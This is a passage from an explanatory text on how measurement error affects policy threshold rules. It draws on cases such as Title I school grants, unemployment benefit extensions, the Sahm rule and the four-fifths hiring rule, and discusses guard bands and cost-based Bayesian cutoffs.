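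The study's better-known figure, that up to 34 percent of countries were misclassified, measures the effect of keeping old cutoffs after a change of formula. The UNDP changed its formula during the 1990s but kept the cutoffs at 0.5 and 0.8. In 1990 the countries closest to the lower cutoff were Morocco and Egypt. The new formula would have given them 0.54 and 0.56, so Wolff and colleagues moved that cutoff to 0.55. The same method moved the upper cutoff to 0.70, and 34 percent of countries then changed category. A referee for the journal suggested a different method, which would have put the cutoffs at 0.62 and 0.76. The 34 percent therefore depends on a judgement about what the categories should mean, although it does show that using a new formula with old cutoffs can misclassify many countries. A further estimate of 21 percent treats the formula changes as random errors, which is also debatable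 because the UNDP made them to improve the index.

The 11 percent figure is the best evidence of the three on measurement error, but it depends on the assumptions that the revised data are correct and that the true value is equally likely to be above or below the published one. The second assumption can be wrong when some true values are much more common than others, as the 0.42 example showed. The UNDP has since revised its methods and categories.

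### Small areas and school funding

When one threshold applies to places of different sizes, the error varies from place to place. Federal grants to American school districts under Title I work this way. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Issues in Allocating Funds by Formula* (2003), a district then needed at least 10 poor children and a poverty rate of 2 percent for a basic grant, and 6,500 poor children or a rate of 15 percent for an additional "concentration grant". In a district of 400 children, the 15 percent threshold is 60 children, so if 64 were poor but the estimate was 59, the district would lose its concentration grant.

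In *Interactions Between Survey Estimates and Federal Funding Formulas*, Zaslavsky and Schirm simulated how such a threshold affects the average grant. They scaled poverty rates so that a typical rate was 1 and set the threshold at 1. An area with an estimate above 1 received a grant equal to the estimate, and any other area received nothing. For each combination of true rate and standard error, they drew 20,000 estimates and averaged the grants.

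| Standard error | True rate 1.3 | True rate 1.1 | True rate 0.9 | True rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Without measurement error, the rule sharply separates a true rate of 0.9 from one of 1.1. As the error grows, the average grant rises more smoothly with the true rate, eventually almost in a straight line. Small areas have small samples and therefore large errors, so the law as written has the least effect on them. A large area with a true rate of 0.9 gets nothing, while a small one with the same rate and a standard error of 0.5 gets 0.57 on average. At a true rate of 1.1, the small area gets less than the large one, averaging 0.84 instead of 1.10.

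The trigger formula explains these results. If $\mu$ is the true rate and $z = (\mu - 1)/\sigma$, the average grant is

$$\mu\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. The first term is the true rate multiplied by the chance of a trigger. The second is an overpayment, which arises because the areas that pass the threshold tend to be those whose poverty the survey has overestimated. This second term is why the average grant for needy areas starts to rise again when the error is very large. That part of the table is unrealistic, as the simulation's authors point out, since normal errors of that size would often produce negative poverty rates.

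A sudden drop from a full grant to nothing is hard to defend, and Zaslavsky and Schirm agree that a gentler transition may be sensible, but they consider random error a poor way to get one. The slope exists only in the long-run average. An area with a true rate of 0.9 and a standard error of 0.25 gets nothing in about two years out of three and roughly 1.17 in the other, and such unpredictable funding makes it hard to hire a teacher. The steepness of the slope also depends on how many households the statistical office interviewed in each area. If the law also guarantees every area most of its previous grant, an area that qualifies once by chance can keep receiving money for years.

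The simulation treats every area separately, although areas usually share a fixed budget. When they do, false triggers take money from districts that really qualify, as the National Research Council notes. Zaslavsky and Schirm show that the relative gains and losses between areas stay the same for formulas that divide a budget in proportion to need.

The Census Bureau can protect respondents by adding random noise to its published figures, but critics feared that this would distort public funding. *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* (Steed et al., 2022) compared the effect of such noise on federal education funding with the effect of errors already in the survey data. The existing errors misallocated far more money, and marginalised groups lost the most. The comparison used a privacy method that the researchers had designed for the purpose, so it doesn't show that any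 amount of added noise would be harmless.

Cui, Gong and colleagues, in *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*, objected to how the study had measured the existing errors. They found its probability model inconsistent and called its estimator inadmissible, meaning that some other estimator is never worse on average and sometimes better. Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023), in *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy*, accepted the proposed alternative as a valuable improvement. They explained that they had drawn simulated estimates from a normal distribution around the published one because nobody knows the true number of poor children.

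This common shortcut causes the same problem as in the Human Development Index study. The published estimate already contains an error, and the simulation adds a second one without accounting for the first. For districts near a threshold, the result can be too high or too low. This casts more doubt on the size of the losses than on the finding that survey error matters more than privacy noise.

### Wrong decisions in unemployment insurance

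Unemployment insurance in the United States provides real, rather than simulated, evidence of how measurement error affects a threshold rule. Jobless workers normally receive benefits for a limited number of weeks, and the law extends this period in states with high unemployment. Officials apply the thresholds to the unemployment rate available at the time, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics later revises. Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019), in *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, compared the length of benefits each state offered with the length it would have offered on the revised rate. The two differed in more than 600 state-months (one state in one month), mostly during the Great Recession and the slow recovery after it.

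Louisiana was one of the states wrongly excluded from extra unemployment benefits. In April 2013 an emergency programme gave 14 additional weeks of benefits to states whose average unemployment rate was above 6 percent. The real-time figure was 5.9 percent in Louisiana and 6.9 percent in Wisconsin, so Wisconsin qualified and Louisiana did not. The revised data put both states at 6.9 percent. An error of one percentage point had therefore denied Louisiana's unemployed workers the extra 14 weeks.

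Sampling error was only part of the cause. The survey covers too few people in most states to give a reliable monthly rate, so the bureau combines it with payroll data and benefit claims in a statistical model. From 2005 the bureau also adjusted the state figures every month to match the national total, dividing any gap among the states in proportion to their size. An unusual sample in one state could therefore change the estimated unemployment rate in neighbouring states. A redesign in 2015 greatly reduced this spillover. In their online appendix, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues find that the redesign, the treatment of unusual survey results and payroll revisions together explain about half of the variation in the revisions to unemployment rates, though the payroll revisions contribute very little. New seasonal adjustments explain another 10 percent. In early 2010, Vermont had the wrong benefit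 length because of an error in its unemployment rate, and the improved method accounts for all of that error.

A designer who allowed only for sampling error would have missed much of this. The spillover also made errors in neighbouring states related, so several states could have errors at the same time.

When the rule set the wrong benefit length, the error typically lasted a few months, because the law keeps an extension on or off for at least 13 weeks after a switch. Errors last much longer when a rule uses data that are rarely updated. Until the 1997–98 school year, the government used the ten-yearly census to distribute Title I money. Census figures took about two years to process and described income in the year before the count, so the old figures could be 13 years out of date before new ones replaced them. A county just below a threshold in the census year could lose money for a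 decade, even if it was above the threshold in every other year.

Errors in the unemployment data also helped researchers study whether longer benefits raise unemployment. This is usually hard to tell because states with longer benefits tend to have weaker economies, but the problem largely disappears when a state gets longer benefits by mistake. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that the extensions during the Great Recession raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. False triggers of this rule therefore seem to have done little damage to the labour market, but people were left without income when the rule failed to trigger.

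### A correct reading that points to the wrong conclusion

Even an accurate index can mislead if it stands in for something else. The economist Claudia Sahm devised a recession rule to trigger fiscal stimulus automatically. By her definition in *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, the rule signals the start of a recession when the average unemployment rate of the last three months is at least 0.50 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months.

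According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, the Sahm rule signalled all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. It also fired too early twice, in December 1959 and October 1969, and once without a recession, in November 1976. Even when the rule is right, a signal in the fourth month means up to three months without stimulus. Employ America points out that people usually design recession rules to avoid false positives, so a recession is still possible when a rule hasn't fired.

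On 2 August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that unemployment had risen from 4.1 percent in June to 4.3 percent in July. The indicator rose from 0.43 to 0.53, and the rule fired. Sahm herself said that it was not the time to panic. Later that month, the Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that employment was still growing, which is inconsistent with a recession. The committee of economists that dates American recessions has not identified one that began in 2024, so the rule now appears to have fired wrongly.

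Measurement may explain part of it. The reading was only 0.03 above the threshold, and the government publishes the unemployment rate rounded to the nearest 0.1. Econbrowser calculated the indicator from current data in August 2024 and got 0.50. When it carried the calculation to two decimal places, it got 0.49, which would not have triggered the rule.

Rounding does not explain the whole episode, because unemployment had clearly risen. Unemployment rises when firms lay people off, but also when more people start looking for work. The rule cannot distinguish between the two, and a better survey would not fix this. A Gini rule would have the same problem if the Gini did rise above 0.40, but for a reason the designers never worried about, such as a large group of students moving into their own low-income households.

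### Testing a rule on past data

Before adopting a rule, a government can check how it would have performed in earlier years. Many such tests use today's version of the historical data, which makes the rule look more accurate than it would have been. Louisiana officials did not have the revised figure of 6.9 percent in April 2013, so a test that uses it would record a correct decision where they made a wrong one.

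A fair test uses only the data officials had on each decision date. If July's figure came out in August, officials could not have acted on it in July. For each date, the analyst finds the latest release published before it in an archive, and takes both the current figure and the history from that release. The real-time Sahm indicator does this for unemployment, using the data available in each month for both the latest rate and the recent rates it is compared with.

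The analyst then applies the rule to these old figures and again to the revised ones, and sorts the results into the four groups used above: correct triggers, false triggers, missed triggers and correct inaction. Both runs should use the same formula and definition, as Wolff and colleagues did, so that a change of definition isn't mistaken for an error in the data. It also helps to compare every first figure with a revision of the same age, say five years later, because recent figures have had less time to change. Revisions can continue for decades. In 2000 the UNDP gave Portugal's development index for 1975 as 0.73, and by 2006 it had raised the figure to 0.79.

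Revised data contain errors too, so some apparent mistakes may be cases in which the first figure was right. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculate that errors in their revised figures cause at most half of the variance in the differences between actual and recalculated benefit lengths, provided those errors are unrelated to the errors in the original figures and no larger on average. The true share is probably lower, because people's spending and beliefs followed the revised figures more closely than the original ones. The test does not detect errors that no revision corrects, such as those that arise when rich households refuse every survey.

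If high first figures tend to be revised down and low ones up, the first figures contain noise that a better estimate could remove. If revisions are unrelated to the first figure, the office was already making good use of what it knew, and the simple calculation for a single estimate (2.3 percent at two standard errors) is about right.

A designer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best record will overestimate how well it will do in future. The Sahm rule's 0.50 threshold came from studying earlier recessions, so its success in those recessions is weaker evidence than it seems. Events after the rule was fixed, such as those of 2024, are a better test. When waiting isn't practical, the designer can choose the threshold using one part of the history and test it on the rest.

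Even then there may be too few triggers to learn much from. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the Sahm rule fired 12 times before 2024, including the two early signals, and one of the 12 was plainly false. That is 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 38 percent. An annual rule on inequality would also produce evidence slowly. With the spread of true values assumed earlier, the running example triggers in about 19 percent of years, so collecting ten triggers would take more than fifty years. Pooling data from several countries or states helps, but less so if their errors are correlated.

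If no archive of old releases exists, the analyst can treat the revised series as the true values, add random errors of the size given in the error budget, apply the rule, and repeat this a few thousand times. The errors should persist from year to year as much as the real ones do. This simulation shows how known errors affect the rule's results, but it can't reveal errors missing from the budget.

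## Requiring statistical confidence before acting

With the cutoff at 0.40, about a third of triggers in the running example are false, given the spread of true values assumed earlier. One way to cut that share is a confidence-band rule, under which the government acts only if the whole confidence interval around the estimate lies above the threshold. The interval is one-sided, so it has a lower limit and no upper one. At the 95 percent level the lower limit is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, and the rule acts when

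$$\hat{G} - 1.645\,\sigma > 0.40, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \hat{G} > 0.40 + 1.645 \times 0.01 \approx 0.4165$$

This is still a threshold rule, but with a guard band of about 0.0165, or 1.645 standard errors. Normally distributed errors exceed this band only 5 percent of the time, so a true value of exactly 0.40 triggers the rule that often, and lower values trigger it less often. The Census Bureau uses the same multiplier for its two-sided 90 percent margins of error, so a designer can use such a margin as the guard band.

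Under the mirror rule, the government acts unless it is confident that the true value is below the threshold. It holds back only if the upper limit of a one-sided interval, 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, is below 0.40. This lowers the cutoff for the estimate to 0.3835.

| True Gini | Acts only if confidently above (cutoff 0.4165) | Plain rule (cutoff 0.40) | Acts unless confidently below (cutoff 0.3835) |
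|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | under 0.1% | 2% | 36% |
| 0.39 | 0.4% | 16% | 74% |
| 0.40 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.41 | 26% | 84% | 99.6% |
| 0.42 | 64% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.43 | 91% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The first rule protects the people who would pay the higher tax, since they rarely pay it when inequality is below the threshold. The mirror rule protects the people whom the designers believe high inequality harms. Both use the same survey and confidence level, and differ only in what the government does when the data are unclear.

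Officials can adopt the first rule unintentionally by treating "not significantly above 0.40" as "not above 0.40". If the true value were 0.41, they would make that mistake in about three years out of four. Requiring 95 percent confidence also amounts to treating a false trigger as about 19 times as bad as a missed one, if all true values are equally common.

### A third zone for unclear readings

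A designer can combine the two rules. The government acts when the estimate is above 0.4165, does not act when it is below 0.3835, and measures again when it is in between. This avoids treating weak evidence as a "no", but the middle zone is wide. The estimate falls into it 90 percent of the time when the true value is 0.40, 74 percent when it is 0.41, and 36 percent when it is 0.42.

Suppose the office then runs a second, independent survey of the same size and averages the two estimates. The standard error falls from 0.01 to 0.0071, which lowers the upper cutoff for the average to 0.4116. If the true value is 0.41, the chance that the government acts after either the first or the second survey is 46 percent, up from 26 percent with only one survey.

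The second look also raises the probability of acting because of noise, from 5 to about 8 percent when the true value is 0.40. To keep it at 5 percent, the designer has to use a multiplier of about 1.88 both times, which puts the cutoff at roughly 0.419 for the first estimate and 0.413 for the average.

These gains depend on the second survey having new errors. Surveying the same households again would mostly repeat the old errors, and waiting for next year's figure would mean measuring a different year. The rule also has to specify what happens to the tax in the meantime. Leaving the tax unchanged would be simplest, but the rule would then have separate thresholds for turning it on and off.

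### Guard bands in metrology

Metrologists, who study measurement, worked out this problem for products. A factory has to decide whether a part meets its specification, using an instrument that has some error. The standard treatment is *Evaluation of measurement data* by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012). The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also publish it as Guide 98-4 (ISO/IEC, 2012).

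The guide distinguishes the range of true values that the specification permits from the "acceptance interval", the range of measured values that the inspector will accept. The gap between the limits of the two ranges is called a guard band. Moving the acceptance limits trades the consumer's risk, that a faulty item passes, against the producer's risk, that a good item fails. If a Gini of 0.40 or less counts as meeting the specification, a missed trigger corresponds to the consumer's risk and a false trigger to the producer's.

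The guide covers two different problems. One is to reach a desired level of confidence for a single measured item, and the other is to reach it on average over many items. The difference matters for the running example. Suppose again that true values have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Out of 1,000 readings, the three rules give these expected numbers:

| Rule | Triggers | False triggers | Missed triggers |
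|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only if confidently above | 52 | 3 | 110 |
| Plain rule | 185 | 61 | 35 |
| Acts unless confidently below | 437 | 280 | 2 |

Under the first rule, 6 percent of all triggers are false. But if a single estimate is exactly 0.4165, the chance that the true value is below 0.40 is 15 percent, because values that high are uncommon. Limiting the chance of error to at most 5 percent for every individual trigger requires a cutoff of about 0.423. The table also shows that the first rule misses 110 of the 159 cases in which the true value is above 0.40.

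The arithmetic applies easily to social statistics. According to ISO/IEC, a best estimate is enough if it comes with an interval and the probability that the interval covers the true value, and a statistical office can supply both. Other parts of the method apply less well. A laboratory can check its instrument against an object of known value, but a statistical office can't check its survey this way because no country's true Gini coefficient is known. A factory can also learn how the true values of its parts vary by testing thousands of similar ones, while a government gets only one reading of one country each year.

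The assumed shape of the error distribution can also change the outcome. In an example from LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, a substance has a legal limit of 2 nanograms per gram and a laboratory measures 3.3. The laboratory declares a violation only if there is a 95 percent probability that the true amount exceeds the limit. The sample passes if the laboratory assumes a lognormal distribution, which is skewed and gives a cutoff of 3.6, but fails if it assumes a normal distribution, which gives a cutoff of about 3.2. Errors in the wealth Gini can be heavily skewed, so the outcome of a rule based on it could also depend on the distribution assumed.

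The laboratory reports this sample as "compliant", although the reading is 65 percent over the limit, because "compliant" here means only that nobody has proved a violation.

### The four-fifths rule on hiring

The four-fifths rule in American employment law sets a threshold on a noisy ratio. It flags an employer if the share of applicants the employer selects from a disadvantaged group is less than 80 percent of the share selected from an advantaged group. In an example from Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, an employer selects 67 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of white applicants. The ratio is 74 percent, so the rule flags the employer.

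Selection rates vary by chance, especially when few people apply. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) studied this in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact: Reasons for caution* by simulating employers that select in two stages. They drew majority and minority applicants from identical populations, so any flag from the rule was a false alarm.

In a simpler hypothetical case with one stage, 200 white and 50 Black people apply, and each has a 30 percent chance of selection. The rule flags this employer about 19 percent of the time, even though the employer treats both groups alike. An investigator can reduce these false alarms by also requiring the difference to be statistically significant, but will then miss more real disparities. In the last column, the true selection rate is 21 percent for Black applicants and still 30 percent for white applicants, a ratio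 of 0.7.

| Requirement for a flag | Flagged when true rates are equal | Flagged when the true ratio is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.8 | 19% | 67% |
| Ratio below 0.8, and a significant difference between the rates | 5% | 34% |
| Ratio confidently below 0.8 | 1% | 15% |

The second and third rows both use a one-sided 95 percent level but test different hypotheses. The usual significance test compares the ratio of the two rates with 1 to determine whether they differ at all. A confidence-band rule, as this section uses the term, requires evidence that the ratio is below 0.8, which is much harder to get with 50 applicants.

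With ten times as many applicants in both groups, the four-fifths rule does well without a significance test. It flags an employer with equal selection rates 0.3 percent of the time and one with a true ratio of 0.7 about 93 percent of the time. At that size or above, a significance test used alone can flag differences too small to matter. Using the ratio and the test together guards against flagging both chance differences and trivial ones, at least for large employers.

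The rule's legal standing was always weaker than its name suggests, and it weakened further in 2026. Raghavan and Kim, who criticise using the ratio to judge whether algorithms are fair, stress that it is not a legal rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal ban on job discrimination. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that under Title VII it can issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

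On 16 October 2026, the EEOC sent a final rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Those parts probably include the guidance on how to identify adverse impact. The EEOC's agenda listed January 2027 as the effective date, and private employers' existing obligations generally remain until the rule takes effect. The civil service's personnel office and the Labor Department had already removed the guidelines from their regulations.

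Employers can still face claims over practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate, because this liability comes from Title VII itself. But an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such claims the lowest possible priority, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Withdraws Longstanding Guidance On Criminal History In Employment* (2026). The federal government has largely stopped pursuing them, which in practice leaves private lawsuits.

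A separate EEOC proposal could have a larger effect on the statistics. It would end employers' duty to keep the data needed to analyze selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. If employers stop collecting those data, it will be impossible to calculate a ratio or run a statistical test.

### The EU's social scoreboard

The European Union compares its member states on a set of employment and social indicators called the Social Scoreboard. It measures inequality by the S80/S20 ratio, the total income of the richest fifth of the population divided by that of the poorest fifth. The results appear each year in the Joint Employment Report. Governments adopted the 2026 edition in March 2026.

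For each indicator, the European Commission rates countries by comparing their level and latest change with those of other member states. The two worst ratings are "to watch" and "critical situation". In a second stage, Commission staff analyse the risks in more detail for countries with worrying results (European Commission, 2026). Such results therefore lead to further analysis rather than directly to a policy, much as in the middle zone of the three-zone rule.

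The inequality figures come from a household survey, and some of them move a lot. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Joint Employment Report* (2025) give these values:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 4.75 | 5.30 | 4.87 |
| Romania | 6.00 | 5.83 | 4.62 |
| Unweighted EU average | 4.65 | 4.71 | 4.62 |

Letters next to some of the figures mark breaks in a series (as for France in 2022), provisional data or too few observations. The table of levels has no standard errors, so a reader cannot tell, for example, how far chance might have moved Malta's ratio in 2023.

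Suppose a rule flagged every country more than half a point above the unweighted average. Malta would have been 0.09 over that line in 2023 and under it in the years before and after. Even a standard error of 0.1 would give a guard band of 0.16, so Malta would not have been flagged.

Romania's ratio fell by 1.21 points in one year, from one of the highest in the EU to exactly the EU average. The share of Romanians at risk of poverty or social exclusion also fell, from 32.0 to 27.9 percent, which suggests that the change was real. But both figures come from the same survey, so an unusual sample could have moved them together.

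The second stage can catch some of this. An analyst who looks closely at Romania may find a pension increase or a change in the survey that explains the fall. But reading the same data more carefully doesn't produce a new sample, so a purely random error could go undetected at both stages.

Using many indicators also offers some protection. On 24 November 2026, the Commission named nine countries for deeper analysis in the next round. Capital's *România pierde teren pe piața muncii* (2026) reports that Romania was one of them, with 13 indicators rated "critical" or "to watch". One problem is that 19.2 percent of its people aged 15 to 29 neither work nor study, against an EU average of 11 percent. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so a confidence band would not change the flag.

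### What a confidence band cannot fix

A band allows only for random error. If the estimate is 0.013 too low, as with the missing millionaire, a true value of 0.42 triggers the 95 percent rule in only 17 percent of years instead of 64 percent. If the estimate is 0.013 too high, a true value just below 0.40 has a 36 percent chance of triggering the rule, although the designer believes the chance is 5 percent. The designer therefore has to correct the estimate for any known bias before applying the band.

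The confidence band also doesn't account for errors of definition. Social Europe's *Europe Grows More Equal Yet Less Content* (2026) argues that the S80/S20 ratio Eurostat presents as EU-wide is a weighted average of the national ratios. Such an average leaves out the income gaps between countries, so a rule meant to respond to inequality among all Europeans would be based on the wrong quantity.

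The 95 percent level is a convention, and there is no statistical reason to prefer any one level over another. At 90 percent, the cutoff in the running example is 0.413, and a true value of 0.41 triggers the rule 39 percent of the time. At 99 percent, the cutoff is 0.423 and the chance falls to 9 percent.

The most serious drawback arises when one rule covers places of different sizes, because smaller places tend to have less precise estimates and therefore wider guard bands. In the school-funding simulation described earlier, the threshold was a scaled poverty rate of 1. Suppose two areas both have a true rate of 1.3. If the law required 95 percent confidence, a large area with a standard error of 0.1 would qualify in 91 percent of years. A small area with a standard error of 0.5 would need an estimate above 1.82 and would qualify in only 15 percent of years. Children in the small area would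 lose funding in most years because the government had interviewed too few people there.

The mirror rule reverses the unfairness, since a small area with a true rate of 0.7, well below the threshold, would receive money in 85 percent of years. Averaging four years of independent data halves the standard error and is often the better remedy. However, it raises the needy small area's chance of receiving money only from 15 to 33 percent, and the average responds slowly when poverty changes.

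## Setting the cutoff from the costs of each mistake

A designer who can say how bad each kind of mistake is can calculate the cutoff instead of borrowing a confidence level. Let $F$ be the cost of a false trigger and $M$ the cost of a missed one, in the same unit. Let $p$ be the probability, given the published estimate, that the true value is above the threshold. Acting is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $F(1-p)$. The expected cost of not acting is $Mp$. Acting is therefore cheaper when

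$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the government should act when the true value is more likely than not to be above 0.40. If a missed trigger does three times as much harm as a false one, a probability of 25 percent is enough. If a false trigger does three times as much harm, the probability has to be 75 percent. Only the ratio of the harms matters, so nobody has to express them in money.

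Medicine has used this kind of rule for decades. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace it to papers that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980. They also mention an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66 percent. If that figure came from the formula above, it implies that a missed case is about 59 times as bad as an unnecessary course of the drug.

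There is usually less evidence on the harm done by mistakes in a social rule, although the study of unemployment benefits suggests that false triggers of that rule do little harm. For a top tax rate, the loss from a false trigger is smaller than the revenue raised, because the government can still spend that money. The loss consists of the economic distortion and the unfairness to the people taxed. The loss from a missed trigger depends on how much harm inequality does, which is much harder to estimate.

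### From a probability to a cutoff

To calculate $p$, the designer needs a prior, a distribution that describes which true values are likely before the new estimate arrives. Suppose again that true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of $\mu = 0.38$ and a standard deviation of $\tau = 0.02$. After an estimate $\hat{G}$ with standard error $\sigma = 0.01$, Bayes' theorem gives a normal distribution with mean

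$$m = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat{G}-\mu) = 0.38 + 0.8\,(\hat{G}-0.38)$$

and a standard deviation of 0.0089. This is the posterior distribution. Its mean is closer to 0.38 than the estimate is, an effect known as shrinkage. An estimate of 0.402 gives a posterior mean of 0.3976 and a 39 percent chance that the true value is above 0.40. The published figure is above the threshold, but the true value is probably below it.

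Setting the posterior probability equal to $F/(F+M)$ and solving for the estimate gives the cutoff

$$c = T + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}(T-\mu) + z\,\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}$$

where $T$ is the threshold and $z$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $F/(F+M)$. The middle term corrects for the prior and here adds 0.005. The last term reflects the costs. It is zero when they are equal and 0.0075 in either direction when one is three times the other.

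| Costs | Probability needed to act | Cutoff | False triggers per 1,000 readings | Missed triggers per 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs three times as much | 25% | 0.3975 | 84 | 25 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.405 | 30 | 56 |
| A false trigger costs three times as much | 75% | 0.4125 | 7 | 93 |

The equal-cost cutoff results in 86 mistakes in total, compared with 96 for the plain rule. With this prior, a cutoff of 0.40 is the best choice only if a miss is about twice as bad as a false trigger, so it is not neutral between the two mistakes.

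The same method explains why requiring 95 percent confidence implies a cost ratio of 19 to 1. With a flat prior, which treats all true values as equally likely, an estimate at the 95 percent cutoff of 0.4165 gives $p = 0.95$, and $F/(F+M)$ equals 0.95 when $F$ is 19 times $M$. With the prior centred on 0.38, the same estimate gives a probability of 85 percent, so the implied ratio falls to about 5.5 to 1.

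The prior can affect the cutoff more than the costs do. If the standard deviation of true values were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the equal-cost cutoff would rise from 0.405 to 0.42, a bigger shift than tripling the cost of a false trigger would cause. Measurement error makes past estimates more spread out than the true values, so a designer who bases the prior on past estimates should first subtract the variance of the error. If past estimates have a standard deviation of 0.0224 and the measurement error has one of 0.01, the true values have a standard deviation of about 0.02, since $0.0224^2 - 0.01^2 \approx 0.02^2$.

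Shrinkage also treats identical readings differently. Suppose two regions both publish an estimate of 0.403, but past values were around 0.38 in the first and 0.42 in the second. Their posterior means are 0.398 and 0.406, so if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the government acts only in the second region. Treating the regions differently is statistically sound, but it would be hard to defend in court. Shrinkage also delays the response when inequality in the first region really has risen.

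### When losses grow with distance

So far we have assumed that a false trigger does the same harm whether the true value is 0.399 or 0.35. It is often more realistic to assume that small mistakes do little harm. Suppose the net benefit of acting is proportional to $G - T$, so that acting does more good the further the true value is above 0.40 and more damage the further it is below. The expected benefit is then proportional to $m - T$, so the government should act whenever the posterior mean $m$ is above 0.40, regardless of the spread or shape of the posterior distribution.

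In the running example, this again gives a cutoff of 0.405, because the mean of a normal distribution is also its midpoint. The two rules can give different results when the distribution is lopsided. If there is a 60 percent chance that the true value is 0.39 and a 40 percent chance that it is 0.43, the fixed-cost rule with equal costs does not trigger action, but the proportional rule does, because the mean is 0.406. Heavy-tailed wealth data can produce such distributions.

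The posterior mean is no longer enough if losses rise at different rates on the two sides of the threshold. If the loss per point of distance from the threshold is three times as large for a miss as for a false trigger, the cutoff is 0.400, and in the reverse case it is 0.410. Both are closer to 0.405 than the fixed-loss cutoffs of 0.3975 and 0.4125, because mistakes now cause the smallest losses in the cases that are hardest to judge.

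### Claxton's case against significance tests

The health economist Karl Claxton extended the result about the mean into a general argument against statistical testing in policy. A health service considering a new treatment can estimate its net benefit, the value of the health gained minus the cost. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argues that the service should choose the option with the higher mean net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. While the service waits for significance, patients get the treatment that is probably worse. In his view, the spread of the distribution matters only for deciding whether to collect more data.

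*Decision curve analysis* defends a similar position with the example of a statistician choosing between two bus routes. The statistician should take the one that looks faster on current data, even if the difference is not statistically significant, and record travel times to improve later choices. The paper adds that proving a significant gain from a medical prediction model could sometimes require a study of millions of people.

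This argument is a reason against using the 95 percent guard band for the Gini rule when losses are proportional. Suppose the estimate is 0.412. The posterior mean is then 0.4056, and there is a 73 percent chance that the true value is above 0.40. A government that demands 95 percent confidence would still leave the tax rate unchanged, which gives the existing rate a large advantage only because it is already in place.

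The argument depends on the premises that the costs of being wrong are symmetrical and that the decision cannot be deferred. A statistician's blog post, *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, states both explicitly. Most of the replies concern the second premise.

Palmer and Smith (1999) show in *Incorporating Option Values Into the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Technologies* that waiting can be better than acting even when the expected benefit is clearly positive. Their example is an irreversible investment of 4,500 that has a 40 percent chance of yielding 400 a year for ever and otherwise yields 200 a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the expected yield of 280 a year is worth 5,600, so investing now has a net value of 1,100. But if the true yield becomes known after a year, the decision maker can wait and invest only if it is 400. Investing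 then would have a net present value of 3,333, so waiting is worth 40 percent of that, or 1,333, which is 233 more than investing now.

The option to wait is valuable here because the information arrives soon and the money can't be recovered. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* shows that this value equals the expected value of the extra data. For an irreversible decision, waiting is better when that value exceeds the cost of collecting the data plus the benefits patients lose in the meantime. Griffin, Claxton and colleagues (2011), in *Dangerous omissions*, add that adopting a treatment can prevent the evidence from being collected, because manufacturers lose their incentive to run trials and withholding the treatment from a control group may become unethical.

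Claxton, Palmer and colleagues later incorporated these points in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (2016). They treat a positive expected benefit as necessary but not sufficient for ordinary approval. Their seven-point checklist also covers irrecoverable costs and whether research can continue after approval. In some cases they would allow a treatment only within a study, even though it is expected to be cost-effective.

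None of this justifies using the significance test, because the value of waiting depends on the stakes and on how soon better data will come, and a p-value measures neither. The case for waiting is weak for the tax in the running example, because the statistical office will run next year's survey whatever the government does, and the government can lower the rate again for only the cost of switching. The case would be stronger for a rule that triggered the construction of housing, which is harder to reverse.

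Irreversibility can also favour acting early. *Investing in climate change adaptation and mitigation* describes two kinds of irreversibility. Spending on equipment that cannot be recovered is a reason to wait, while permanent environmental damage is a reason to act early. The same applies to social rules, since a worker who loses a home because unemployment benefits ended too soon does not get it back when the bureau revises the figures.

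### Choosing a cutoff without an agreed prior

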